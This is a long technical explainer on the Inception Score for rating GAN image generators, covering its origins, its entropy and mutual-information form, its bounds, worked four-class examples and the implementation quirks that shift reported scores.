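# The Inception Score: how it measures generated images by classifier confidence and class diversity

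## What problem was the Inception Score meant to solve?

The Inception Score is a single number that rates an image generator, a model that turns random noise into pictures. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as an automatic substitute for human judgments of image quality. The method runs a large set of generated images through an existing image classifier. The score is high when the classifier is confident about what each image shows and its answers for the whole set are spread across many categories.

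The need for the Inception Score arose with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. By 2016 GANs had a reputation for producing sharper images than other methods, but nobody had a good way to quantify this.

### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator, *G*, takes a vector *z* of random noise and outputs an image, *G(z)*. The discriminator, *D*, takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real, meaning that it came from the training data. Each training step updates the discriminator to better distinguish real images from generated ones, and updates the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. If both networks are flexible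 enough, the contest has an equilibrium in which generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image.

Training lowers a cost (or loss) for each network. The discriminator's is

$$J^{(D)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\log D(x) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)$$

where the first average runs over real images and the second over noise vectors. The cost is small when *D* gives real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. In the simplest version of the game the generator's cost is the same quantity with the sign reversed.

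The loss used to train most neural networks also measures their progress, because it compares their output with fixed data. In a GAN, each network's loss depends on the other network, which keeps changing. If a discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image, its loss is log 2, about 0.69. This can happen because the generator is perfect, or because the generator is terrible and the discriminator has learned nothing. GANs from different laboratories also have different discriminators, so a lower generator loss in one may only reflect a weaker discriminator.

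The losses may not settle either. Salimans and colleagues give a toy case in which one player adjusts *x* to minimise *xy* while the other adjusts *y* to minimise −*xy*. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0, but gradient descent circles that point and never reaches it. They write that GANs "lack an objective function", which makes it hard to compare models.

### The missing likelihood

Log-likelihood was the standard measure for other kinds of generative model. Researchers held back some images during training, then calculated the average logarithm of the probability that the finished model assigned to each one. A higher value means that the model predicts unseen images better. With base-2 logarithms and whole-number pixel values, the negative of the log-likelihood is the average number of bits that an ideal compression scheme based on the model would need to store an image.

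A GAN's generator draws samples without computing the probability of any given picture, and training doesn't require that probability either. Estimating it afterwards is possible but difficult.

The usual workaround was the Parzen window estimate. The researcher draws thousands of samples from the generator, centers a small Gaussian on each one, and treats the sum of the Gaussians as the model's probability density. The researcher then computes the log-likelihood of held-out images under that density. Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, used this estimate to compare a standard GAN with their own, which builds an image from coarse to fine. They conceded that the estimate performs poorly in high-dimensional spaces, but they had nothing better for models without an explicit density.

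*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed how poorly the estimate worked by applying it to several models of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A GAN scored 225 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Real training images, which should have scored highest, got 243. The highest score, 313, went to a trivial model that clustered the training digits into 10,000 groups and output the group averages at random. Because the estimate ranked averaged digits above real ones, it was of little use for ranking generators.

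Even an exact likelihood would not have shown whether a model generates good images, because a model can do well on either likelihood or visual quality and poorly on the other. Theis and colleagues give a simple example of each case. In one, a lookup table that stores training images and outputs them at random produces excellent pictures but assigns very low likelihood to any image outside the table.

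For the opposite case, take a model *p* with excellent likelihood and mix it with white noise *q*, so that the mixture draws from *p* only 1% of the time. Ninety-nine samples in a hundred are now static. The log-likelihood barely moves, since

$$\log[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)] \;\ge\; \log p(x) - \log 100$$

and log 100 is only about 4.61 nats. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, the gap between two models can run to thousands of nats. So someone who cares about how the pictures look has to examine the pictures. Theis and colleagues accept that for image synthesis, though they warn that judging a model by its samples favours models that memorise their training data.

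### Mode collapse

Examining pictures one at a time can also miss mode collapse, a serious problem for GANs. A mode is a region where the data are concentrated, such as one type of object or one style of image. In mode collapse, a generator produces only a few kinds of output, or just one, whatever noise it receives.

The standard illustration uses points on a plane instead of images. The training data form eight clusters arranged in a circle, and a good generator should produce points from all eight. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) being the work that popularised a remedy of the same name,

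 a plain GAN never manages this. Its generator puts nearly all its points on one cluster, moves to the next when the discriminator has learned to reject the first, and goes on round the circle without ever covering it.

Salimans and colleagues attribute the collapse to the discriminator processing each example separately. The generator therefore gets no signal that its images are too similar, and they all move towards whichever point the discriminator currently rates as most realistic. Once the discriminator learns to reject that point, the identical images move away from it together.

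According to Goodfellow, complete collapse is rare with real images, but partial collapse is common, with the generator repeating the same colours or textures or producing several views of the same dog. Each image might look fine by itself. The eight-cluster test shows that measuring quality alone can be badly misleading. In *VEEGAN* (2017), a paper on reducing mode collapse, a plain GAN scored 99.3% for sample quality because all its samples sat on one cluster. An unrolled GAN reached 7.6 of the eight clusters on average, but only 35.6% of its samples counted as high quality. Any useful score for GANs therefore had to assess the whole set of outputs as well as each image.

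### Judging by eye

Before 2016, papers mostly printed a grid of samples and left readers to judge. Denton and colleagues went further by testing images on 15 volunteers. Each volunteer saw an image for 50 to 2,000 milliseconds, then a grey mask, and clicked a button to say whether the image was real or generated. The images came from three GANs and the real dataset, and the volunteers gave about 10,000 answers. They judged around 40% of the best model's samples to be real, compared with 10% or less of the standard GAN's samples and over 90% of the real images.

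The gap between the models is too wide to be explained by a few careless clicks, but the percentages apply only to that experiment. Viewing time, for example, affects how often people are right, which is why Denton and colleagues varied it.

Salimans and colleagues moved the same kind of test to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. They found that the verdicts varied with the setup of the task and the raters' motivation. Showing raters their mistakes changed the results drastically, because they learned to spot flaws in generated images and judged similar images more harshly. The same generator would therefore score worse in a paper that used trained raters than in one that used untrained raters. A fixed classifier is not affected by feedback or motivation, and anyone can download the same one.

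### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and the Inception network

Salimans and colleagues chose a classifier trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. It learned from the set used for an annual competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail. This set has 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs, which the organisers gathered from Flickr and other search engines and had Mechanical Turk workers check. Some categories are narrower than others, such as the 120 dog breeds, which the organisers included to test fine distinctions.

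CIFAR-10 is much smaller than ImageNet, and researchers often used it to test image generators. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It has a single class for dogs, compared with ImageNet's 120 breeds.

The Inception network is an image classifier from Google. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) describes the version that Salimans and colleagues cite. It takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each ImageNet category. On the ImageNet competition's validation photographs, the best single network's first guess was wrong 21.2% of the time, and its top five guesses did not include the right category 5.6% of the time.

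The last step inside the network turns raw outputs, which can be any numbers, into probabilities. The function that does this, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each raw output and divides by the total:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i)}$$

Suppose the classifier had three categories instead of 1,000, and its raw outputs for a photograph of a slim grey dog were 5 for whippet, 3 for Italian greyhound and 1 for school bus. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. This list is the conditional label distribution, written *p(y|x)*, the probability of each label *y* given the image *x*. The probabilities always sum to 1 and there is no entry for "none of these", so the classifier divides all the probability among the three categories even when the image shows no recognizable object.

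### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities from information theory turn such lists into a score. The first, entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. If one category has all the probability, the entropy is zero. If three categories are equally likely, it is log 3, or about 1.10 nats, the maximum for three categories. The entropy for the dog photograph above is 0.44 nats because the classifier is fairly confident but has some doubt about the breed.

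The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. To compute it, we take the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's for each category, multiply it by the first distribution's probability, and add up the results. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It is 0.66 nats between the dog photograph's distribution and an even split over the three categories.

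KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Measuring from the even split to the dog photograph gives 1.04. The Inception Score always measures from each image's distribution to the average over all images.

### What the 2016 paper was about

Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score in a paper that is mostly about making GAN training more stable. One technique, feature matching, trains the generator to reproduce the average values of features inside the discriminator, instead of maximising the discriminator's output. Another, minibatch discrimination, gives the discriminator information about how similar each image is to the others in its batch, so that it can detect a collapsing generator.

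The other main subject is semi-supervised learning, which means training a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The method adds a "generated" class to the classifier's usual list and uses the same network as the discriminator. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, a single network misclassified about 93 test digits on average. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error rate was 18.63%, compared with 19.58% for CatGAN, an earlier method.

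Feature matching produced better classifiers but unattractive images, while minibatch discrimination produced good images but worse classifiers. Classification error could rank the models as classifiers, but the researchers also needed a measure of the images themselves. They used the Inception Score to check what happened when they removed one technique at a time.

"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" covers the score in one paragraph of its section on image quality and does not mention it in the abstract. The conclusion gives it more weight. It lists the lack of a proper evaluation metric as one of two problems that had held GANs back, and it calls the paper's answer a partial solution. In a December 2016 tutorial, co-author Ian Goodfellow still listed evaluation among the open research problems and wrote that there was "no clearly justified way to quantitatively score samples".

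## How does the score combine confidence in each image with spread across classes?

Salimans and colleagues expected a good generator to produce recognisable and varied images. An image of a recognisable object should give a conditional label distribution, *p(y|x)*, with low entropy, because the classifier puts most of the probability on one category. A varied set of images should give a marginal label distribution, *p(y)*, with high entropy. The marginal is the average of all the conditional distributions, so its entry for whippets, for example, is the average whippet probability across all the generated images.

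Neither expectation is much use alone. A generator that produces the same convincing whippet 50,000 times fully meets the expectation of confidence, but its marginal is the same list of probabilities the classifier gives that one image, so the marginal's entropy is low. If a generator produces only formless grey smears and the classifier gives each one a flat list of probabilities, the marginal is also flat and has the highest possible entropy, even though the classifier isn't confident about any of the images.

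Low entropy is also a slightly narrower requirement than good image quality. Salimans and colleagues describe measuring an image's "objectness", and Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, interpret it as confidence that the image contains a single object. A sharp picture of a dog beside a bus could score lower because the classifier has to split the probability between the two.

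### The formula

The score combines both expectations in one expression:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here *x* is a generated image and *y* is a class label. There are *K* possible labels, and *K* is 1,000 for a classifier trained on the ImageNet competition set. Written out, the KL divergence from the image's own label distribution to the average one is

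$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(k\mid x)}{p(k)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over images from the generator, and exp raises *e* to the power of the result. All logarithms here are natural.

To calculate the score, researchers run every image through the classifier and average the resulting lists of class probabilities to get *p(y)*. They then compute the divergence of each image's list from that average, take the mean of the divergences, and exponentiate it. In theory, the averages cover everything the generator could produce, so using a finite sample introduces errors.

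The divergence is large when the image's list differs greatly from the average list, which happens when the classifier is confident about the image and the set includes many images of other classes. The divergence is small if the image's list is flat or if every other image has the same list.

If the formula measured the divergence from the average to the image instead, every class that a confident image did not show would add a large amount to the divergence. The divergence would be infinite for an image with all its probability on one class if other images used other classes. In the order that Salimans and colleagues chose, the result is finite and splits into two entropies.

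### Splitting the score into two entropies

Take the logarithm of the score and write out the divergence:

$$\log \mathrm{IS} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p(k\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(k\mid x)}{p(k)}$$

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so this becomes

$$\log \mathrm{IS} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p(k\mid x)\log p(k\mid x) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p(k\mid x)\log p(k)$$

The sum on the left is the negative of the entropy of one image's label distribution. Its average over images is −*H(y|x)*, where *H(y|x)*, the conditional entropy, is the average entropy of the images' label distributions.

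In the sum on the right, log *p(k)* is the same for every image, so the average over images applies only to *p(k|x)*. By definition, the average of *p(k|x)* is *p(k)*. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p(k\mid x)\log p(k) = \sum_k p(k)\log p(k) = -H(y)$$

where *H(y)* is the entropy of the marginal. Putting the two parts together,

$$\log \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y\mid x)$$

The log of the score is the spread of predicted classes across the whole set minus the classifier's average uncertainty about each image. Hu, Leung and Farnia (2024), in *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models*, call the first term diversity and the second fidelity. These names are convenient as long as "diversity" means diversity of predicted classes and "fidelity" means the classifier's confidence. The formula does not compare the generated images with real ones.

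Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2017) reach the same decomposition in *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D_r(x)) Alternative*. They use it to show that the Mode Score, a variant with an added term for the training data's class distribution, always equals the Inception Score because the addition cancels out.

### The score as mutual information

The difference *H(y)* − *H(y|x)* is the mutual information between *x* and *y*, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

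To see why the term applies, imagine picking a generated image at random and then picking a label at random, using the classifier's probabilities for that image. The probability of getting image *x* together with label *k* is *p(x, k)* = *p(x) p(k|x)*. The usual definition of mutual information compares this joint probability with what it would be if image and label were unrelated:

$$I(x;y) = \sum_x\sum_k p(x,k)\,\log\frac{p(x,k)}{p(x)\,p(k)}$$

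Substituting *p(x) p(k|x)* for the joint probability cancels *p(x)* inside the logarithm. What remains is the average KL divergence, as Barratt and Sharma show in their appendix. (For continuous images an integral replaces the sum over *x*, and the argument is the same.)

Someone guessing the label before seeing the picture has uncertainty *H(y)*. After they see the picture and the classifier's probabilities for it, their uncertainty is *H(y|x)* on average. The log of the score is this drop in uncertainty. With base-2 logarithms, the drop is measured in bits, so a score of 8 means 3 bits, as much information as the answers to three well-chosen yes-or-no questions can give.

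The score is computed from the classifier's predictions, whether or not they are correct. If the classifier swapped the labels "ship" and "truck" but kept the same confidence, the score would not change. It measures how reliably the classifier separates the images into groups, whatever the groups are called.

### The lowest and highest possible scores

The score always lies between 1 and *K*. The lower limit follows from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number *t*, log *t* is at most *t* − 1, and the two are equal only at *t* = 1. Applying this to two distributions *p* and *q*, and summing over the classes to which *p* gives some probability,

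$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k} \;\le\; \sum_k p_k\left(\frac{q_k}{p_k}-1\right) = \sum_k q_k - \sum_k p_k \;\le\; 0$$

The last step holds because the *p* values add up to 1 and the *q* values, over the same classes, add up to at most 1. Each image's divergence is therefore at least zero, and so is the average, which makes the exponential of the average at least 1.

The score equals 1 exactly when every image's divergence is zero, which requires every image to have the same label distribution as the average. The classifier must therefore give every image the same probabilities, whatever they are. All the probabilities have to match, not only the top class. If the classifier gives one image 97% for whippet and another 60%, their distributions differ and the score is slightly above 1.

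For the upper limit, it helps to compare the marginal with the uniform distribution *u*, which gives each class a probability of 1/*K*. The divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y)\,\|\,u\bigr) = \sum_k p(k)\log\bigl(K\,p(k)\bigr) = \log K - H(y)$$

Rearranging this for *H(y)* and substituting it into the entropy formula gives

$$\log\mathrm{IS} = \log K \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y)\,\|\,u\bigr) \;-\; H(y\mid x)$$

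The log score is log *K* minus a penalty for uneven use of the classes and a penalty for doubt about individual images. Neither penalty can be negative, so the score can't exceed *K*. It equals *K* exactly when both penalties are zero, meaning that the marginal is uniform and the classifier gives every image a probability of 1 for one class.

A softmax output is never exactly 0 or 1, so a classifier can only approach this limit. The limit is also not necessarily a good target for a generator. If the training photographs contain more dogs than buses, a generator that reproduces those proportions scores lower because its classes are uneven.

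The classifier determines *K*. With the standard ImageNet categories, the maximum score is 1,000, even if the generator was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In *Poolformer*, a master's thesis on generating audio, Gallo Fernández (2025) proves the score's limits for any *K* and describes scoring spoken digits with a ten-class classifier. A perfect score there would be 10, so comparing it with an ImageNet score would be meaningless.

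### Why take the exponential?

Salimans and colleagues explain the exponential in half a sentence: it makes the values easier to compare. Barratt and Sharma consider it purely aesthetic and recommend leaving it out, partly because the log has a direct meaning as mutual information. Taking the exponential can't change which of two generators comes out ahead, since the larger log always gives the larger score. (It can make a difference when one averages the scores of several subsets, which is another reason Barratt and Sharma object to it.)

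The exponential changes the unit from nats to something closer to a number of classes. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022), which introduces another diversity measure, explains that ecologists use the same conversion to measure biodiversity. A forest with *n* equally common species has an entropy of log *n*, and the exponential turns that back into *n*. If some species are rarer than others, the result is lower than the actual count. Ecologists call the result the effective number of species, meaning the number of equally common species that would give the same entropy.

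The effective number can also be calculated for a single image. The label distribution for the photograph of a slim grey dog had an entropy of 0.44 nats. The exponential of 0.44 is about 1.55, so the classifier's uncertainty is equivalent to an even choice among roughly one and a half classes.

Because subtracting logs corresponds to dividing, the score is a ratio of two effective numbers:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \frac{e^{H(y)}}{e^{H(y\mid x)}} = \frac{\text{effective number of classes in the whole set}}{\text{effective number of classes per image}}$$

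The number on the bottom is a geometric mean over the images, since it is the exponential of an average of logs.

Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) develops this ratio for a region divided into habitats. It divides the effective number of species in the whole region by the typical effective number in one habitat. The result is the effective number of isolated habitats, meaning habitats of equal size with no species in common. For generated images, each image is a habitat and each class is a species. A score of 9 then means the set is as well separated as nine equal groups of images that the classifier never confuses with one another.

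The score is only a rough count of the classes a generator can draw. A generator that evenly covers nine perfectly recognisable classes scores 9, but so does one that evenly covers 90 classes if the classifier is typically as unsure about each image as if it were choosing evenly among ten classes.

Friedman and Dieng point out that effective numbers make ratios and percentages meaningful. A generator that goes from 10 perfectly separated classes to 20 doubles its score. On the log scale, its score rises from 2.30 to 3.00 nats, a gain of 0.69, the same as going from one class to two. The doubling is probably easier to interpret in a table of results.

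The ecological version also shows a limit that is easy to overlook in the original formula. The effective number of isolated habitats can't exceed the number of habitats, so a sample of 100 images can't score above 100, however good the generator is and however many classes the classifier has. Salimans and colleagues recommend a large sample, such as 50,000 images, because part of the score measures diversity.

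### An example with four classes

Suppose a classifier has four classes (cat, dog, ship and truck) and a generator produces four images. Whenever the classifier gives one class a probability of 97%, it gives each of the other three 1%.

In the best set, there is one image for each class. The marginal is 25% for every class, and each image has the same divergence from it:

$$0.97\log\frac{0.97}{0.25} + 3\times 0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.25} = 1.3152 - 0.0966 = 1.2186$$

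The exponential of 1.2186 is 3.38. The entropy formula gives the same answer, because the marginal's entropy (log 4, or 1.3863) minus each image's entropy (0.1677) is also 1.2186. The score is below 4 only because the classifier has 3% doubt about each image.

The table compares this set with four others.

| The four images | *H(y)* | *H(y\|x)* | log IS | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Varied and clear:** each 97% on its own class | 1.3863 | 0.1677 | 1.2186 | 3.38 |
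| **Collapsed:** all 97% on the same class | 0.1677 | 0.1677 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **Blurred:** all 25% on every class | 1.3863 | 1.3863 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **Half missing:** two cats and two dogs, all at 97% | 0.7912 | 0.1677 | 0.6235 | 1.87 |
| **Hazy:** each 78% on its own class, the rest shared evenly | 1.3863 | 0.7686 | 0.6177 | 1.85 |

The collapsed and blurred sets both get the minimum score of 1, even though they would call for different repairs to the generator. The collapsed set might be four excellent pictures of the same dog, and the blurred set four grey smears. They score the same because all four images within each set have identical lists of class probabilities, so seeing a particular image gives no information about its label beyond what the average list gives. Each list has an entropy of 0.1677 in the collapsed set and 1.3863 in the blurred one, but in both sets the average list has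 the same entropy as the individual lists, so subtracting one from the other gives 0.

The half-missing and hazy sets show the same ambiguity in the middle of the range. The half-missing generator never draws a ship or a truck. Its marginal is 49% cat, 49% dog, 1% ship and 1% truck, or about 2.21 effective classes. Dividing by 1.18 effective classes per image gives a score of 1.87. The hazy generator covers all four classes but has 2.16 effective classes per image, so its score is 4 divided by 2.16, or 1.85. Raising the confidence in the hazy images from 78% to about 78.2% would make the two scores equal.

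So a score of about 1.9 from this classifier could result from half the classes being missing, from all the images being somewhat unclear, or from a mixture of the two. Readers cannot tell which if a paper gives only the final number. Anyone who has computed the score already has both entropies and could report them separately. Zhou and colleagues, for example, plot the entropy of the marginal on its own during training.

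How much the score drops for missing classes compared with unclear images depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a generator that omits 500 of them and draws the others with perfect clarity scores 500. A generator that covers all 1,000 evenly also scores 500 if the classifier gives each image about 93.5% for its main class and spreads the remaining 6.5% evenly over the other 999. If that 6.5% all went to one other class instead, the score would be about 785, because the same amount of doubt lowers the score less when it falls on one class than when it is spread over hundreds.

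The example also shows that an image's contribution to the score depends on the other images in the set, because the marginal is averaged over all of them. The same picture of a dog, classified with the same 97% confidence, contributes 1.2186 nats in the varied set, 0.6235 in the half-missing set and 0 in the collapsed set.

Hu and colleagues wanted to find the best of several generators while producing as few images as possible. The standard methods for this kind of search, known as multi-armed bandit algorithms, assume that each trial returns a reward and that the goal is the highest average reward. The Inception Score isn't the average of separate rewards, so Hu and colleagues had to derive new error bounds for it before they could adapt one of those methods.

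### Where the idea came from

The formula is closely related to an earlier training method, as Salimans and colleagues acknowledge. *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Learning with Categorical Generative Adversarial Networks* (Springenberg, 2015) introduced CatGAN, a GAN whose discriminator sorts images into *K* categories instead of labelling them real or generated. The aim was to learn a good classifier from images with few or no labels.

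Springenberg set three requirements for the discriminator. It should be certain about the category of each real image, uncertain about the category of each generated image, and it should use all the categories equally. The generator had two requirements: the discriminator should be certain about the category of each generated image, and the images should be spread equally over all *K* categories. These are the two expectations behind the Inception Score, and Springenberg expressed them with the same two entropies. The generator's loss is

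$$L_G = -H(y) + H(y\mid x)$$

where both entropies come from the discriminator's probabilities for generated images. This is the negative of the log Inception Score, with the discriminator in place of the Inception network. Each training step that lowers the loss raises the score that the current discriminator would give.

The big difference is that CatGAN's discriminator changes during training, while the Inception network is fixed. The discriminator's objective includes the mutual information between real images and their categories, plus a term that rewards uncertain predictions on generated images. If the generator finds an easy way to get confident predictions, the discriminator can learn to be less confident about those images. The Inception network was trained on labelled photographs, and nothing in that training taught it to be uncertain about generated images.

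The idea of maximising this mutual information is older than GANs. Springenberg traces it to regularized information maximization, a clustering method that Krause, Perona and Gomes published in 2010, and cites related work on unsupervised classifiers by Bridle, Heading and MacKay from 1992. The 2010 method adjusts a classifier until it confidently sorts a fixed set of images into evenly filled groups. The Inception Score instead uses a fixed classifier to compare different sets of images.

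Springenberg also found that a classifier can sort images confidently and evenly into groups that don't match the real categories. In early experiments on the MNIST digits, a classifier could separate the data neatly into ten classes by using two or three of them for common noise patterns and merging several real digits. The two entropies don't rule this out. CatGAN addressed the problem by training the classifier against the generator. The Inception Score instead relies on categories that people had already defined and labelled.

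CatGAN worked well for training classifiers. One version learned to sort MNIST digits into 20 categories without any labels. Springenberg then used 100 labelled examples to match those categories to the ten digits, and the classifier got 4.27% of the test digits wrong.

Springenberg used the two-entropy formula in CatGAN's training objective but not as a measure of image quality. To judge the generated images, he showed samples and computed the Parzen window estimate. CatGAN got 237 nats on MNIST, slightly more than the original GAN, but he warned that such comparisons can be misleading.

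Salimans and colleagues made that change. They report "less success" using an objective of this kind for training than for evaluation, but give no figures for the training attempts. They also advise using the score only as a rough guide, and only for generators trained on some other criterion.

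## How is the score computed, and what can change the number?

Salimans and colleagues recommended dividing the sample into ten batches of 5,000 images and applying the formula to each. Most later code follows these steps:

1. Generate 50,000 images from random noise.
2. Resize each image to 299 by 299 pixels and scale the pixel values to the range that the Inception network expects.
3. Run the classifier and keep the list of class probabilities for every image.
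4. Divide the 50,000 lists into ten splits of 5,000.
5. In each split, average the lists to estimate *p(y)*.
6. Compute the KL divergence of each list from its split's average, take the mean of the divergences, and exponentiate it.
7. Report the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores.

For a split of *N* images, steps 5 and 6 are

$$\hat p(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(k\mid x_i), \qquad \mathrm{IS}_N = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid x_i)\,\|\,\hat p(y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

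The hat on $\hat p$ means it is estimated from a sample. The same images supply both the individual lists and the average, which affects the score.

### What the standard deviation measures

The number after the ± sign is normally the standard deviation of the ten split scores. It shows how much the score varies between sets of 5,000 images when the generator and the classifier stay the same. The mean of ten independent splits varies less than any one of them, and its standard error is the standard deviation divided by √10 (about 3.2). OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.evaluation.metrics.inception_score*, part of a popular image-generation library, describes its second output as a standard error, but the code returns the standard deviation without this division.

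Chong and Forsyth measured this spread directly in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019). They trained BigGAN, a large GAN that takes a class label as input, on CIFAR-10 and scored 50 sets of 5,000 images. The scores averaged 8.44 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so a ten-split mean for that generator would be uncertain by about 0.04.

None of this measures how much retraining the generator changes the score. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same recipe produce different generators. The original BigGAN paper, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), reports a score of 9.22 on CIFAR-10. That is 0.78 higher than the score of the version Chong and Forsyth trained, a gap more than six times the standard deviation between their sets of images. The two training set-ups may also have differed, but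 the spread between splits couldn't have shown that either.

Measuring the variation between training runs requires training several times. *Deciding When to Switch* (2026), a paper on GAN training, uses five random seeds for each method. It scores 50,000 images after every 5,000 generator updates, takes the best score from each run, and averages the five. Picking the best checkpoint raises the result slightly, since some checkpoints score well by luck. *Deterministic Decomposition of Stochastic Generative Dynamics* (2026) reports the older measure of spread, the standard deviation over splits.

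### The choice of network

Barratt and Sharma scored the same real photographs with three versions of the Inception network, each time dividing them into ten splits of 5,000. One version was the TensorFlow network in the code that most papers used, and the other two came from the PyTorch and Keras software libraries.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet validation images | Score of CIFAR-10 training images | Score of ImageNet validation images |
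|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 75.6% | 11.24 ± 0.11 | 63.0 ± 8.3 |
| PyTorch | 77.2% | 9.74 ± 0.15 | 63.7 ± 7.9 |
| Keras | 77.7% | 10.85 ± 0.18 | 65.9 ± 8.6 |

The PyTorch and Keras networks are almost equally accurate, but the Keras score for CIFAR-10 is 11.5% higher. A generator that scored 10 would rank above real photographs with the PyTorch network and below them with the other two. Barratt and Sharma point out that gaps of this size could easily explain the difference between a record-setting model and its rivals.

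They attribute the differences to the networks' weights, which vary between training runs because training is random. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because they describe the TensorFlow network as an older architecture, and different libraries may also prepare the images differently. The cause hardly matters to anyone comparing published scores, since changing the library brings all of these differences at once.

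The same problem affects the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a 2017 metric that compares Inception features of generated and real images (lower is better). *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports one case where the FID is 5.30 with TensorFlow's weights and 3.69 with PyTorch's, and recommends the official TensorFlow network for any comparison between papers. It also cites earlier evidence that changing the network leaves the ranking of models by FID roughly the same, which would make comparisons within one paper safer.

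### Quirks in the code

The network in the original code has 1,008 outputs, although the ImageNet competition has 1,000 classes. According to a GitHub discussion reproduced in Lightrun's *Why choose num_classes=1008 when creating the model*, the eight extra outputs exist for compatibility with an older system inside Google. The original score includes all 1,008. The maintainer of a widely used FID package calls this a bug, but says that anyone who wants scores comparable with earlier papers has to reproduce it. The effect is probably small, because a trained network should give the unused outputs little probability.

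The last layer of a classifier usually adds a constant, called a bias, to each logit, the raw output that the softmax turns into probabilities. Leaving out these constants can change the score. TorchMetrics' *Inception Score*, the documentation of a PyTorch library, lists the default network output as "logits_unbiased", meaning logits without the constants. The name does not refer to statistical bias, which the score also has.

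Image preparation also varies. Barratt's *inception score pytorch* (2017) enlarges small images by bilinear interpolation, which blends the nearest pixels. Its instructions give the input range as 0 to 1 in one place and −1 to 1 in another. If the network expects −1 to 1, images supplied in the 0 to 1 range are scored as pale images with half the contrast. OpenMMLab defaults to bicubic interpolation, which uses a larger neighbourhood of pixels, and warns that results may be unreliable without one particular implementation of it.

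Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, reports that Parmar and colleagues found that common deep-learning libraries often introduce jagged artefacts when they resize images, and that such small inconsistencies can change the FID drastically. Their figures are for FID, but the Inception Score uses the same resizing step, so it is exposed to the same errors.

### Why did real ImageNet photographs score only 63?

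Barratt and Sharma's ImageNet scores look far too low. The BigGAN paper also scored ImageNet's validation photographs, and got 166 at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels, 234 at 256 by 256 and 241 at 512 by 512. (The training photographs scored even higher, at 233, 377 and 348, because the classifier had learned from those very images and was more confident about them.)

Barratt and Sharma's own figures also point to a higher score. They report that the classifier's output on ImageNet validation images has an average entropy of 1.97 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 3.9 classes. The validation set has 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. If the average of all the predictions were spread just as evenly across the classes, the score would be 1,000 divided by 3.9, or about 255. That is close to BigGAN's figures for the larger images and four times the reported 63.

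A likely explanation is that the images were in class order, though this is only an inference. Each of the ten consecutive splits of 5,000 would then contain about 100 classes, so its marginal would be much narrower than that of the whole set. Barratt's published code would produce such splits from a sorted dataset, because it reads images in their stored order and cuts the predictions into consecutive blocks. The CIFAR-10 scores would not be affected, because CIFAR-10's training images are stored in random order.

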